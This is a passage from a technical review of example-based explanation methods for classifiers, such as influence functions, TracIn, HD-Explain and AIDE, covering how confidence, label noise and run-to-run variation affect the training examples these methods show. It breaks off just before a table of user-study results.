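However, this only works if the network's features place the photograph near others of the same kind of animal. The jay that a model mistook for a heron, apparently because of the wetland behind it, would probably have herons in wetlands as its nearest neighbours, so their labels would all match the wrong prediction.

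Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, argues that learned boundaries run through regions with little training data, where a few examples can shift them. He took three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used their features to find the three training pictures closest to each test picture. The farther away these neighbours were, the fewer of them belonged to the test picture's true class, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.49. Neighbours were also slightly farther away when the prediction was wrong. In one of the networks, a ResNet-34, the average distance was 4.10 for wrong predictions and 3.99 for correct ones, so distance alone is a poor sign of error.

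Schneider then averaged the network's output for each test picture with its outputs for the neighbours. If a misplaced boundary had caused an error, this averaging should correct it. It changed only about 1 per cent of the predictions on ImageNet. On smaller datasets it raised accuracy by up to about three points, for example from 50.5 to 53.6 per cent for a VGG13 network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Averaging only the neighbours' outputs lowered that network's accuracy to 44.8 per cent. So the neighbours can reveal some misplaced boundaries, but most of the errors must have come from overlap or from features that had already misplaced the picture.

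Random label noise can look like overlap. Suppose somebody replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the training labels with random wrong ones from the other $K-1$ classes. A class that had probability $p$ near the test input then has probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

among the recorded labels. With ten classes and a fifth of the labels wrong, a photograph that is certainly a cat has $p' = 0.8$. A model that learns these probabilities will give "cat" a confidence of 0.8, and the chance that all five neighbours have the label "cat" falls from 100 to 33 per cent. Confidence and label agreement fall together although the photograph is perfectly clear.

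The other labels can show whether class overlap or random label noise is responsible. If cats overlap with dogs, most of the other labels will be "dog". Random noise spreads them over nine classes, with about 2 per cent of the neighbours in each, and the pictures with these labels are clearly cats. A network that memorises wrong labels may be very confident about a clear cat even when several of its neighbours have false labels, so its confidence no longer tracks how well the neighbours' labels agree. Schneider's averaging helped more as he shuffled more of the training labels, which fits the idea that correctly labelled neighbours can outweigh wrongly labelled ones.

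### Why confidence could still affect gradient scores

Confidence by itself only rescales the gradient scores. But uncertain inputs also tend to lie near a boundary between classes, which can make the list of chosen training examples better or worse.

Near a boundary, the model is often also unsure about the training examples that resemble the test input, so these examples have large residuals. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives a relevant training example's label a probability of 0.6. An outlier whose label has a probability of 0.05 outranks that example if the outlier's feature product with the test input is at least 42 per cent as large. Far from the boundary, the relevant example's label might have a probability of 0.99, and the outlier's feature product then needs to be only about 1 per cent as large. By this reasoning, irrelevant outliers should be more of a problem in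 explanations of *confident* predictions. However, if training data are sparse near the boundary, as Schneider argues, the most similar examples there resemble the test input less, so outliers can outrank them more easily.

The list of examples may also hide the overlap. In a two-class model with non-negative last-layer features, all the supporters have the predicted label, even at a confidence of 0.51. The nearby dogs that make a "cat" prediction uncertain are all opposers. A system that displays only the top five supporters would therefore show five cats whether the confidence was 0.51 or close to 1.

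With more than two classes, overlap can instead bring in examples whose labels seem unrelated. If cats overlap only with dogs, nearly all the probability not given to "cat" goes to "dog", and a dog labelled "frog" can then support "cat". So confidence matters here only if uncertain predictions more often give most of the remaining probability to one other class. That seems likely when two classes overlap, but it depends on the dataset.

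Numerical error can make explanations of confident predictions worse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, a probability of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to 1 once the predicted class's raw score leads the others by about 17. The residual's entry for the predicted class is then zero, so part of the test gradient disappears. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports a similar problem for training examples with TRAK, a faster relative of datamodels. Very large raw scores produced zeros in one of the method's terms and therefore in the influence scores. Leaving that term out did no harm and often improved the scores' predictions of how changes to the training data would affect the model.

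Rounding is unlikely to be the main problem, though. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the errors of a method that traces an example's effect through the training steps. Floating-point precision and random variation between GPU calculations contributed relatively little. Much more error came from treating the model as if a simpler optimiser had trained it, and from assuming that small changes have proportional effects. For the language model GPT-2, accounting for the real optimiser raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at one learning rate. The study doesn't separate confident from uncertain predictions.

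### When training runs disagree

The clearest way for low confidence to spoil an explanation is through the choice of label. Most systems explain the predicted class, and near a boundary that class can change from one training run to the next. Nematov and colleagues prove a useful relation for two classes. If the model gives "cat" a probability of $p$, a training example's influence score for the label "cat" is its score for "dog" multiplied by

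$$-\frac{1-p}{p}$$

At $p = 0.55$ this factor is −0.82, so the two explanations are nearly mirror images, with supporters and opposers exchanged.

Suppose one training run gives "cat" a probability of 0.52 and another gives it 0.48. The two networks hardly differ, but the system explains "cat" for one and "dog" for the other, so every supporter becomes an opposer. If the log-odds of "cat" vary across runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, a prediction with a typical confidence of 0.55 changes class in about a third of the runs, and one with a confidence of 0.95 practically never does. Explaining the same label for every run would prevent supporters and opposers from swapping.

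Datamodels face this problem because they summarise many networks. Nematov and colleagues observed that a datamodel may explain the opposite label when the input is ambiguous or mislabelled. They attribute this to disagreement among the networks used to fit the datamodel, about 20 per cent of which predicted a different class from the model under study. But if the other 80 per cent agreed with that model, disagreement alone would be unlikely to reverse the explanation. In their example, a picture shows both a dog and a fish, the recorded label is "fish" and the model predicted "dog". A datamodel normally tracks the margin of the class recorded as correct, so it would explain "fish" for this picture even if every network predicted "dog". The networks do disagree on ambiguous inputs, but the choice of label may account for the reversed explanation.

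Scores can also change when the label stays the same. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training and 200 test images. They changed either the random initial parameters or the order of the training data and compared the scores from pairs of runs. The overlap in this table is the share of the top-scoring tenth of training examples that two runs had in common. Random rankings would overlap by about 10 per cent.

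| Score | New initial parameters: rank correlation | New initial parameters: overlap | New data order: rank correlation | New data order: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 56% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 62% | 0.98 | 84% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% | 0.77 | 82% |
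| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 55% | 0.96 | 71% |

Influence functions gave almost unrelated rankings of the training examples from one run to the next. Even the most stable methods replaced more than a third of their top 10% of examples when the initial parameters changed, and a displayed list of five examples could well change more.

Low confidence probably did not cause this instability. The networks in this study were 95 to 100 per cent accurate, and 0s and 1s are easy to tell apart, so most of the predictions were probably confident. However, K and Søgaard average over all the test images, which could hide less stable explanations for the few ambiguous ones. The least sensitive methods also did worst at finding training examples that the researchers had poisoned, so a stable explanation is not necessarily a good one.

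The actual effect of a training example may vary as much as the estimates do. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, therefore treated each effect as a random quantity. They trained small networks from ten starting points, with and without each training image, and kept five checkpoints from each run. The images were digits from three classes, 150 for training and 900 for testing. For each of the 135,000 pairs of training and test images, they tested whether the effect of removing the training image could be distinguished from the variation between runs.

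The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for a set of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. Pure noise would give an average of about 0.5 in a well-calibrated test, so for most CIFAR-10 pairs the experiment could not detect an effect of the single training image. Some pairs had stable effects, and Nguyen, Seo and Oh recommend relying on influence scores only for those. The average for the digits fell to 0.03 when the runs shared their initial parameters and differed only in how training images were grouped into batches.

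The gradient cosine was an exception in this study, as it was in the class test. Its average p-value for the digits was 0.003 across different starting points, although the effects it was meant to estimate varied widely. The researchers call this overconfidence. A user who reran the explanation and got the same pictures might wrongly conclude that those pictures always matter. No method's average scores correlated with the average effect of removing an image.

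Measuring only how a training example changes the average output can miss its effect on the spread of outputs across training runs, which matters especially for uncertain predictions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) compares the distribution of outputs across training runs with and without an example. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average output most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the outputs much more spread out. The paper also identifies MNIST digits whose removal changed the spread a lot but the average little, and retraining confirmed these changes.

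Suppose every run that includes a certain training picture gives an image near a class boundary a 0.55 probability of "cat". Without that picture, half of the runs give 0.90 and the other half 0.20. The average is still 0.55, so a score based on the average is zero, even though the picture made all the runs predict "cat" instead of only half.

K and Søgaard recommend averaging influence scores over several trained models, and they found the averages much more stable. For an ambiguous input, the scores should all be computed for the same label, or the average will mix explanations of "cat" with explanations of "dog". An average also describes the training procedure and may not fit the one model that made the prediction. Individual explanations can change between training runs even when benchmark scores stay the same, because those scores summarise a method's overall accuracy. *dattri* (2024),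 a software library for comparing attribution methods, reports that benchmark scores varied little over five training runs, except for methods that scored close to zero.

### Evidence that comes close

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the stability of feature-based explanations at different levels of confidence. SHAP gives each feature of an input a share of the credit for the prediction. It usually estimates these shares from random samples, so its result can change even if the model doesn't. When a model confidently refused one loan, two SHAP runs on that model shared none of their top three features. The researchers note that earlier work had linked uncertain predictions with unreliable explanations, but they conclude that high confidence doesn't guarantee stable ones. Example-based methods have other sources of randomness, so this result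 may not apply to them.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, come closest to comparing faithfulness. For several networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They then removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn, retrained, and compared the actual changes in loss with the estimated changes. Among the networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation was higher for the high-loss image in nine of eleven comparisons. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, for example, it was 0.36 for the high-loss image and 0.09 for the median one.

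These comparisons, each based on only two test images, do not show that explanations are more faithful when confidence is low. The model gives very little probability to the true label of the highest-loss image, so it probably misclassifies that image with high confidence. The residual under the true label is therefore large, which makes the effects of removing training images large enough to stand out from the noise of retraining. If a system explained the predicted label instead, the residual for the same image would be tiny.

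The retraining may also be at fault. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated one of these experiments 50 times on a small dataset of flower measurements and found no significant effect of network size on accuracy, contrary to Basu and colleagues. With a network for MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, a sign that the network had left the minimum it started from. Such a jump could easily hide the small effect of one training image on a confident prediction. They still found poor agreement for the larger networks, so the dispute is partly about whether the problem lies in the estimates or in the retraining used to check them.

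Confidence is more directly related to how many training examples would have to be removed to change a prediction. With two classes, the log-odds are 0.20 at a confidence of 0.55 and 2.94 at 0.95. If each removal lowered the log-odds by the same amount, changing the confident prediction would take about fifteen times as many removals. A list of five examples would then include a much larger share of the examples needed to change the uncertain prediction than of those needed to change the confident one.

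Real predictions vary widely in how many training images they depend on. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to choose which training images to remove for each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough to cause a misclassification on average over several runs. Changing labels had a stronger effect, and 35 well-chosen wrong labels were enough to change the prediction for half of the test images. The researchers don't relate these numbers to the models' confidence.

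Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, plot the number of training texts removed to reverse a prediction against the predicted probability. They used logistic regression to classify texts, including film reviews, tweets and school essays, and searched for a small set of such training texts for each prediction. They found sets for 78 per cent of the film reviews when the model used word counts, and retraining almost always confirmed the reversal. They found sets for only about 10 per cent of the essays.

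As expected, predictions with probabilities nearer to 0.5 tended to change after fewer training texts were removed. But in many cases removing a small set changed the prediction even when the model was moderately or highly confident, so confidence would have been a poor guide to how much those predictions depended on a few texts. In one case, the model had classified a favourable film review as negative, and the prediction changed when the researchers removed a single negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs but otherwise had little in common with it.

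## Why does HD-Explain, which matches individual examples, fail on uncertain predictions?

Most of the methods discussed so far estimate how a training example affected the model's parameters, and several of them return the same few pictures for many different inputs. HD-Explain, which Sarvmaili and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, instead compares the test input directly with each training example. It is good at finding pictures that look like the test picture, but when a network misclassified a bird as a cat with low confidence, HD-Explain returned a deer. This is probably because the part of its score that separates two competing classes is close to zero when the model gives them similar probabilities, so raw pixel similarity determines the ranking.

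### From a test of fit to a similarity score

HD-Explain takes its score from a statistical test of whether data fit a distribution. The test relies on Stein's identity, which holds for a smooth probability density $p$ and any smooth function $\phi$ for which $p(x)\phi(x)$ goes to zero far from the centre:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\phi(x)\,\frac{d}{dx}\log p(x) + \phi'(x)\right] = 0$$

For the standard normal distribution, the slope of $\log p$ is $-x$. With $\phi(x) = x$, the expression in brackets is $1 - x^2$, which averages zero because the variance is 1. If the data have a mean of zero but a variance of 4, the average is −3, which shows that the distribution fits them poorly.

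The Stein discrepancy is the largest such gap over a family of functions. The kernelized version uses a family for which the discrepancy is the average of a score $\kappa(a, b)$ over all pairs of data points. Sarvmaili and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes this discrepancy small between a classifier and its training set. Rotating the data or changing the class proportions increased it on an artificial dataset. HD-Explain uses $\kappa$ to score the test input against each training example, and presents the training examples with the highest scores as the explanation.

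The theory doesn't justify that last step. It concerns the average score over all pairs, and a pair with a high score increases the discrepancy, so in the original test it would count as evidence of a poor fit. Whether a high score means support for a prediction depends on what the score contains.

The test also needs a probability for the picture, which a classifier doesn't provide. The researchers therefore assume that the model and the data agree about the pictures, treat every picture in the dataset as equally likely, and treat the label as continuous. They concede that this looks hasty and is probably valid only for explaining predictions.

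### The four terms

Let $a$ be the test input together with its predicted label, and $b$ a training example together with its recorded label. Each is a single list of numbers. For CIFAR-10, the list has 3,072 pixel values followed by ten numbers for the label, with a one at the label and zeros elsewhere. The trained model enters the score only through the slope of the label's log-probability along this list:

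$$s = \big(\nabla_x \log p_y(x),\; \log p(x)\big)$$

The input gradient, $\nabla_x \log p_y(x)$, measures how each pixel affects the log-probability of the label. The other part, $\log p(x)$, lists the log-probabilities of all ten classes.

The score also needs an ordinary measure of similarity, $k(a,b)$. The default is the RBF kernel, $e^{-\gamma\|a-b\|^2}$, which equals 1 for identical lists and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a speed set by $\gamma$. The full score is

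$$\kappa(a,b) = \operatorname{trace}(\nabla_a \nabla_b k) + k\, s_a \cdot s_b + \nabla_a k \cdot s_b + \nabla_b k \cdot s_a$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\operatorname{trace}(\nabla_a \nabla_b k)$ | Raw similarity, without the model |
| $k\, s_a \cdot s_b$ | Similarity of the input gradients and of the log-probabilities, multiplied by raw similarity |
| $\nabla_a k \cdot s_b$ | Whether the training label's log-probability rises in the direction from the test input to the training example |
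| $\nabla_b k \cdot s_a$ | Whether the predicted label's log-probability rises in the direction from the training example to the test input |

Sarvmaili and colleagues conjecture that the last two terms reflect how the prediction would change if a training example lay closer to the test input. With the RBF kernel, the whole score simplifies to

$$k(a,b)\,\big[\,2\gamma D - 4\gamma^2\|a-b\|^2 + s_a \cdot s_b + 2\gamma\,(a-b)\cdot(s_a - s_b)\,\big]$$

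where $D$ is the length of the list, 3,082 for CIFAR-10. The researchers' own account of the trace term leaves out the part with $\gamma^2$. Raw similarity therefore multiplies everything in the score, including the terms that depend on the model.

The training label has little effect on the kernel. A different label adds 2 to the squared distance between two lists, which is as much as changing every pixel value by about 0.025 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The log-probabilities don't depend on the recorded label.

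One advantage of HD-Explain is that it needs little storage and compute. For each training example, it stores one model-dependent number per pixel value and one per class, or 3,082 in total for CIFAR-10. A full gradient of the ResNet-18 used in the experiments has about 11 million entries. HD-Explain also ran faster than influence functions on every dataset, even though the researchers restricted influence functions to the last layer.

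### Finding the original picture

Sarvmaili and colleagues tested whether HD-Explain finds the right individual example by using slightly altered copies of training pictures as test inputs. The best explanation of a copy should be the original. They made 30 copies per picture, for more than 300,000 trials on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), microscope images of ovarian cancer and MRI scans of brain tumours.

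When the alteration was a little random noise, HD-Explain found the original in more than 80 per cent of trials, compared with at most 10 per cent for influence functions, TracIn and representer points. Coverage is the number of different training examples shown divided by the total number of places in the lists. It was between 10 and 50 per cent for the three older methods and much higher for HD-Explain. The older methods tended to give similar lists to all inputs with the same predicted class.

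This is weaker evidence for HD-Explain than it seems. The noise was so small that a nearest-neighbor search on raw pixels would almost certainly have found the original without using the model, but the comparison didn't include one. The test also treats the original as the only right answer, although influence scores can easily rank an outlier above an original that the network classifies confidently. TracIn was at a further disadvantage because it used only the final checkpoint and the last layer.

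HD-Explain found the original picture less often from a mirrored copy than from a noisy one. A horizontal flip usually leaves the subject recognisable but moves most of the pixels. The performance of methods that use last-layer features dropped less. The researchers had included flipped pictures in training, so the network should give a picture and its mirror image similar probabilities. The drop therefore probably comes from the parts of HD-Explain's score that compare pixels position by position. The inverse multiquadric kernel, which falls more slowly than the RBF kernel at large distances, did better overall, especially on flipped pictures. A linear kernel did worse than both but still beat the older methods.

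None of these experiments removed the chosen examples and retrained the network. Sarvmaili and colleagues aim to explain one trained model. They distinguish this from data attribution, which estimates how training examples affect any model trained in the same way. So if HD-Explain returns a deer, the deer picture resembles the test picture in pixels and in the model's response, but that doesn't show that the deer caused the prediction.

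### A frog, a deer and a misclassified bird

The researchers show one CIFAR-10 picture for each of three situations, with the top three training pictures that each method chose. For a confident and correct prediction of "frog", HD-Explain returned similar brown frogs. For an uncertain but correct prediction of "deer", it returned deer on grass. For the bird that the model classified as a cat with low confidence, HD-Explain's examples included a deer, which is neither the predicted class nor the true one.

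Representer points also returned training examples from another class for the bird. Influence functions and TracIn chose nearly identical pictures that matched the label "cat", but the researchers saw no clear resemblance to the bird. They found a similar pattern for an SVHN picture of a 7 that the model had misclassified with low confidence.

Influence functions kept to the predicted label, although in the experiments by Hanawa and colleagues they failed the identical class test on about nine in ten CIFAR-10 inputs. Those experiments used full gradients of small models, while Sarvmaili and colleagues used last-layer gradients of ResNet-18. The last-layer features of a standard ResNet-18 are averages of ReLU outputs and so can't be negative, which means that no training example labelled with the strongest rival class can be a supporter in a gradient dot product. Yolcu and colleagues also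 found a high class-test rate for last-layer influence functions on ResNet-18, so a list of three cats is not surprising.

A larger network would not by itself have produced this agreement. With MobileNetV2, the gradient dot product passed the class test of Hanawa and colleagues on only 26 per cent of CIFAR-10 inputs. A single test picture is also weak evidence of how often a method's labels match. Even if each choice independently had only a 50 per cent chance of matching, all three would match one time in eight.

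The mismatch from representer points is harder to explain. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method uses only the final layer's features. When these can't be negative, only examples with the predicted label can raise the raw score of "cat". The mismatch could have arisen because the retuned last layer predicted a different class for such an uncertain picture, or because the software ranked examples by absolute value, which mixes examples that lower the score with those that raise it.

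### The stated limitation

Sarvmaili and colleagues noticed that HD-Explain's best matches shared colours, backgrounds and object positions with the test picture, and wondered whether the method depended too much on such details. They compared its top choice with that of plain RBF similarity for four correctly classified pictures. RBF similarity chose a deer for a car, a deer for a dog, and a bird and a deer for two horses. HD-Explain chose an example from the right class all four times, so the model-dependent terms helped in these cases.

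They then lowered the score at which a training picture counted as an explanation and examined the weaker matches for four test pictures. Only two of the twelve matches shown have the same label as their test picture. The matches for a car, for example, included a deer and two ships. The product $s_a \cdot s_b$ was low for weak matches, and the model was less confident about them. The researchers conjecture that HD-Explain relies more on raw similarity in such cases. They write that overlapping class boundaries and noisy data can lead it to choose examples from other classes, especially when a prediction is correct but uncertain.

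The evidence for this claim about uncertain predictions is weak. HD-Explain gives the twelve pictures low scores, so a list of the top three would not normally include them. The low confidence also seems to be the model's confidence on the training pictures, not the test pictures. The researchers illustrate only one uncertain but correct CIFAR-10 prediction, the deer, and it received a good explanation. They also say the reduced product causes the low confidence, but the formula implies that low confidence reduces the product, because less confident predictions have log-probabilities that are smaller in absolute value.

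### A ten-class calculation

A simple calculation with invented probabilities, not taken from Sarvmaili and colleagues, shows when raw similarity could dominate the score. It covers only the log-probability part, $\log p(x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \log p(x)$.

Suppose there are ten classes, and the model gives every training picture a probability of 0.99 for one class and about 0.0011 for each of the others. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.01 and −6.80. If the test input has the same probabilities as a training picture, with the same top class, the product is about $9 \times 6.80^2$, or 416. If the top classes differ, only eight classes have a small probability for both inputs, and the product is about 370.

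Now suppose the test input has probabilities of 0.45 for cat and 0.40 for dog, with the remaining 0.15 spread evenly over the other eight classes:

| Test input | Confident cat picture | Confident dog picture | Confident frog picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 cat | 416.5 | 370.3 | 370.3 |
| 0.45 cat, 0.40 dog | 222.6 | 221.8 | 201.1 |

All the products fall when the model is uncertain, which alone wouldn't change the ranking, but the cat picture's lead over the dog picture also shrinks from 46 to 0.8. Raw similarity multiplies these products, so a dog picture can overtake a cat picture on this part of the score if its raw similarity is 0.4 per cent higher. For the confident prediction, it would have to be about 12.5 per cent higher.

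Similarity between raw inputs is a poor way to choose between classes. When Hanawa and colleagues selected the training image with the smallest pixel distance to each CIFAR-10 test image, its label matched the predicted class only 24 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

The calculation supports the researchers' conjecture mainly for the two competing classes. A frog picture that the model classifies confidently would still need about 11 per cent more raw similarity than a cat picture, almost as much as when the model is sure of its prediction. The deer picture chosen for the misclassified bird therefore fits this account best if "deer" was the model's second choice, but the researchers don't give the probabilities. If the model had instead given "cat" a probability of 0.30 and divided the rest evenly among the other classes, a picture from any of those classes would need only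 about 6 per cent more raw similarity than a cat picture.

Another weakness of the log-probability part is that it favours training pictures with extreme probabilities, which affects confident predictions as well. For the test input with a confidence of 0.99, a dog picture that the model classifies with a confidence of 0.999 has a product of 496, compared with 416 for a cat picture at 0.99. This bias is the opposite of the gradient dot product's bias towards high losses. Raw similarity and the other parts of the score may often correct for it, but four well-chosen matches don't show how often.

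### Confidence and wrong labels

Confidence can directly change HD-Explain's ranking, although it can't do so in the gradient scores. The input gradient equals $-J_x^{\top} r$, where $r$ is the residual and $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the raw class scores with respect to the pixels. The product of two input gradients is therefore

$$r_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, J_{x,\text{test}}\, J_x^{\top}\, r$$

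This product has the same form as a gradient score, with pixels in place of parameters. If confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.45 while the derivatives and the split among rival classes stay the same, the product becomes 55 times as large for every training example. It then makes up a larger share of HD-Explain's sum, so training examples with large residuals, including many mislabelled ones, can rise in the ranking.

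The log-probability part can also fail to exclude training examples with wrong labels. If the model classifies a training picture as a cat with 0.99 confidence, the picture gets the same product whether its recorded label is "cat" or "dog". HD-Explain could therefore show a picture of a cat labelled "dog" as support for "cat", and a check of the labels would count it as a class mismatch.

This may also be why the full version of HD-Explain was poor at finding mislabelled examples. Sarvmaili and colleagues gave 100 CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels in each of 30 runs and ranked the training pictures by their scores with themselves. With the RBF kernel, this self-score is

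$$2\gamma D + \|\nabla_x \log p_y(x)\|^2 + \|\log p(x)\|^2$$

Only the input gradient depends on the recorded label. The log-probability part is large for any picture that the model classifies confidently, whether the label is right or wrong, so it can mask the gradient's signal.

### Logarithms or probabilities?

The formula in the main text of Sarvmaili and colleagues' paper uses log-probabilities, but the pseudocode in the appendix stores plain probabilities, and an appendix to an earlier version also uses them. This makes a large difference. With plain probabilities, the confident test input has a product of 0.980 with a confident cat picture and 0.002 with a confident dog picture. The uncertain input has products of 0.446 with the cat, 0.397 with the dog and 0.020 with the frog.

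On this part of the score, the dog picture would now need about 12 per cent more raw similarity to overtake the cat picture, so the two are no longer nearly tied. But these products can't exceed 1, and the trace term may outweigh them. For example, if $\gamma$ is one divided by the length of the list, the trace term contributes almost 2 for very similar pictures, before it is multiplied by $k$. Raw similarity could then dominate the score because the model-dependent part is small, even if that part separates the classes well. Either version could explain a mismatch, but they would rank the training pictures differently, and the confidence of those pictures would matter much less with plain probabilities.

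### Comparing features instead of pixels

As a remedy, Sarvmaili and colleagues suggest HD-Explain\*, which applies the same formula to the network's last-layer features instead of the pixels. Flipping the pictures affected this version less, and it was much better than the full version at finding the wrong labels. It replaces the input gradient with the gradient with respect to the features, $-W^{\top} r$, where $W$ holds the last layer's weights and $r$ is the residual. The length of this gradient depends only on $W$ and $r$, which may make a wrong label easier to detect.

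Both versions use the same probabilities, so changing to features doesn't restore the lost difference between cats and dogs. With logarithms, the two products are still 222.6 and 221.8. But when the products are this close, features indicate class much better than pixels do. In the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, the training picture nearest in last-layer features belonged to the predicted class for 75 per cent of CIFAR-10 inputs with the small network and almost 100 per cent with MobileNetV2. The picture nearest in pixels did so for 26 per cent with either network.

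HD-Explain\* should therefore show fewer examples from unrelated classes. But cats and dogs near the boundary between the two classes can also have similar features, so a cat the model is unsure about may still have dogs among its nearest neighbours. Sarvmaili and colleagues don't measure how often either version's examples match the predicted class at different confidence levels, so we don't know how much HD-Explain\* improves the examples for uncertain predictions.

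## What should be shown when the prediction is wrong or ambiguous?

Even with a method that finds relevant examples, two choices remain when the prediction is wrong: whether to explain the predicted label or the true one, and whether to include examples that count against the prediction. Developers looking for the cause of an error can use all of these examples. The choice is harder for people who must decide whether to accept a prediction. Showing them only examples of the predicted class tends to make errors look acceptable. Examples from other likely classes help them reject errors but also lead them to reject more correct predictions.

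### Predicted label or true label

Suppose a model that classifies photographs as dogs or fish gives a fish a 0.9 probability of being a dog. If the influence scores use the label "dog", the supporters are the training examples that made the wrong answer more likely. If the scores use the label "fish", they show what would have prevented the error. The opposers are then the examples whose removal should help most, and the supporters are the kind of example the training set needs more of.

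When there are only two classes, the relation that Nematov and colleagues proved implies that swapping the predicted label for the true one reverses the sign of every score and multiplies its size by the odds of the wrong class. The two lists therefore rank the training examples in opposite orders. With dog first and fish second, the photograph's residual is $(-0.1, 0.1)$ under the label "dog" and $(0.9, -0.9)$ under "fish", so the scores for the true label are nine times as large. At a confidence of 0.99, they would be 99 times as large. If a developer averages scores over many errors, the confident errors will dominate the average when the true label is used and contribute little when the predicted label is used.

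With three classes, the training examples that oppose one label are no longer always the ones that support another. In an invented example, a model gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.30 for cat, 0.60 for dog and 0.10 for frog. The photograph's residual is $(0.30, -0.40, 0.10)$ under "dog" and $(-0.70, 0.60, 0.10)$ under "cat". A training picture labelled "frog", to which the model gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, has a residual product of −0.125 with the first and −0.175 with the second. It opposes both labels, because training on it raises the probability of "frog" and lowers the other two. A developer who looked only at the opposers of "dog" might mistake this picture for evidence in favour of "cat".

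Explaining the true label requires knowing it, so this option suits debugging. A user who doesn't know the true label can ask about the predicted class, or about each likely class in turn.

### AIDE's four groups

AIDE, the method of Nematov and colleagues, shows examples on both sides. It computes influence functions and sorts the training examples by the sign of their score and by whether their label matches the predicted class:

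| Group | Influence on the prediction | Label | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Positive | Predicted class | The test input resembles these |
| Support by contrast | Positive | Other class | The test input lacks what these have |
| Oppose | Negative | Other class | The test input resembles these, so the other class may be right |
| Oppose by contrast | Negative | Predicted class | The test input lacks what these have, so the prediction may be wrong |

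This grouping treats class mismatch separately. The dogs that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish would go in "support by contrast", and the training 7 that hurt the prediction for another 7 in "oppose by contrast". In a two-class model, however, an example can enter either contrast group only if the kernel product is negative. AIDE relies on the inverse Hessian to make it negative, so which examples enter these groups depends on how well the software approximates that matrix.

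AIDE first discards weak scores. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the quartiles of all the scores for a test input, it keeps positive scores above $Q_3 + 3(Q_3 - Q_1)$ and negative scores below $Q_1 - 3(Q_3 - Q_1)$. From each group it then picks a small set $E$ of examples, one at a time, to maximise

$$\sum_{z \in E}\big(0.2\,|I(z)| + 0.8\,P(z)\big) + 0.5\,D(E)$$

Here $P$ is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the training example and the test input, and $D$ is one minus the average similarity between the chosen examples. Proximity keeps out the outliers that influence every prediction, but a mislabelled or odd example can still appear if it resembles the test input. Allowing such examples probably helped AIDE find the exceptions to the planted spam rules, which RelatIF mostly missed.

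The choice of label affects this sum. For the fish that the model called a dog with 0.9 confidence, using scores for the true label instead of the predicted one would give influence nine times as much weight relative to proximity, because the formula doesn't rescale the scores. The first step would keep the same examples with either label, since the quartiles change with the scores.

The groups AIDE displays depend on what the user wants to do. It shows the two supporting groups for a correct prediction, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one. Somebody therefore has to know which case applies, and a user who wrongly believes a prediction is correct will see only the groups that favour it. The system could use low confidence to identify ambiguous predictions, but a confident error would look like a correct prediction.

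### A fish with people in the picture

Nematov and colleagues illustrate the groups with a photograph of a fish that their model classified as a dog. The images in the "support" and "oppose" groups consistently showed people, while the fish images in "support by contrast" did not. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to treat people as a sign of a dog. Fish pictured with people count against the prediction because the model learns from their labels that people can appear with fish too.

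If AIDE had explained the label "fish", the groups would have contained the same candidates, but "support" and "oppose" would have swapped names, as would the two contrast groups. The pictures of fish with people would then have been in the "support" group for the correct label, which makes it easier to see that the remedy is to add more pictures like them.

The researchers also found people in other fish photographs that the model had misclassified. This fits their explanation, but they did not count the people in the training set, compare error rates for fish with and without people, or retrain with more fish of the right kind. The ordinary influence-function list also pointed to people, as they acknowledge, but AIDE added the contrast between the groups.

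Their ambiguous text message is a joke about thousands of old ladies with tattoos in forty years' time. It is labelled "spam", and the model also predicted "spam". The three supporters, all labelled "spam", are a joke about how drivers judge slower and faster drivers, a message about children who fear the dark and grow into teenagers who stay out all night, and an affectionate message to one person. The three opposers are personal messages labelled "ham".

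Nematov and colleagues infer that whoever labelled the data treated aphorisms as spam and that the model learned this rule. Two of the supporters fit this explanation, but the affectionate message isn't an aphorism and may be mislabelled. Three messages can't show whether the model learned a general rule or relied on a few similar jokes. The list is still useful because, unlike a confidence score alone, it shows that the prediction rests on labels many people would dispute.

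### What users said about AIDE

The researchers asked 33 volunteers about one correct, one wrong and one ambiguous prediction. Sixteen described themselves as experts or advanced in machine learning, and 17 as intermediate or beginners. The table gives the share who agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction, together with the counts from the paper's more detailed results:

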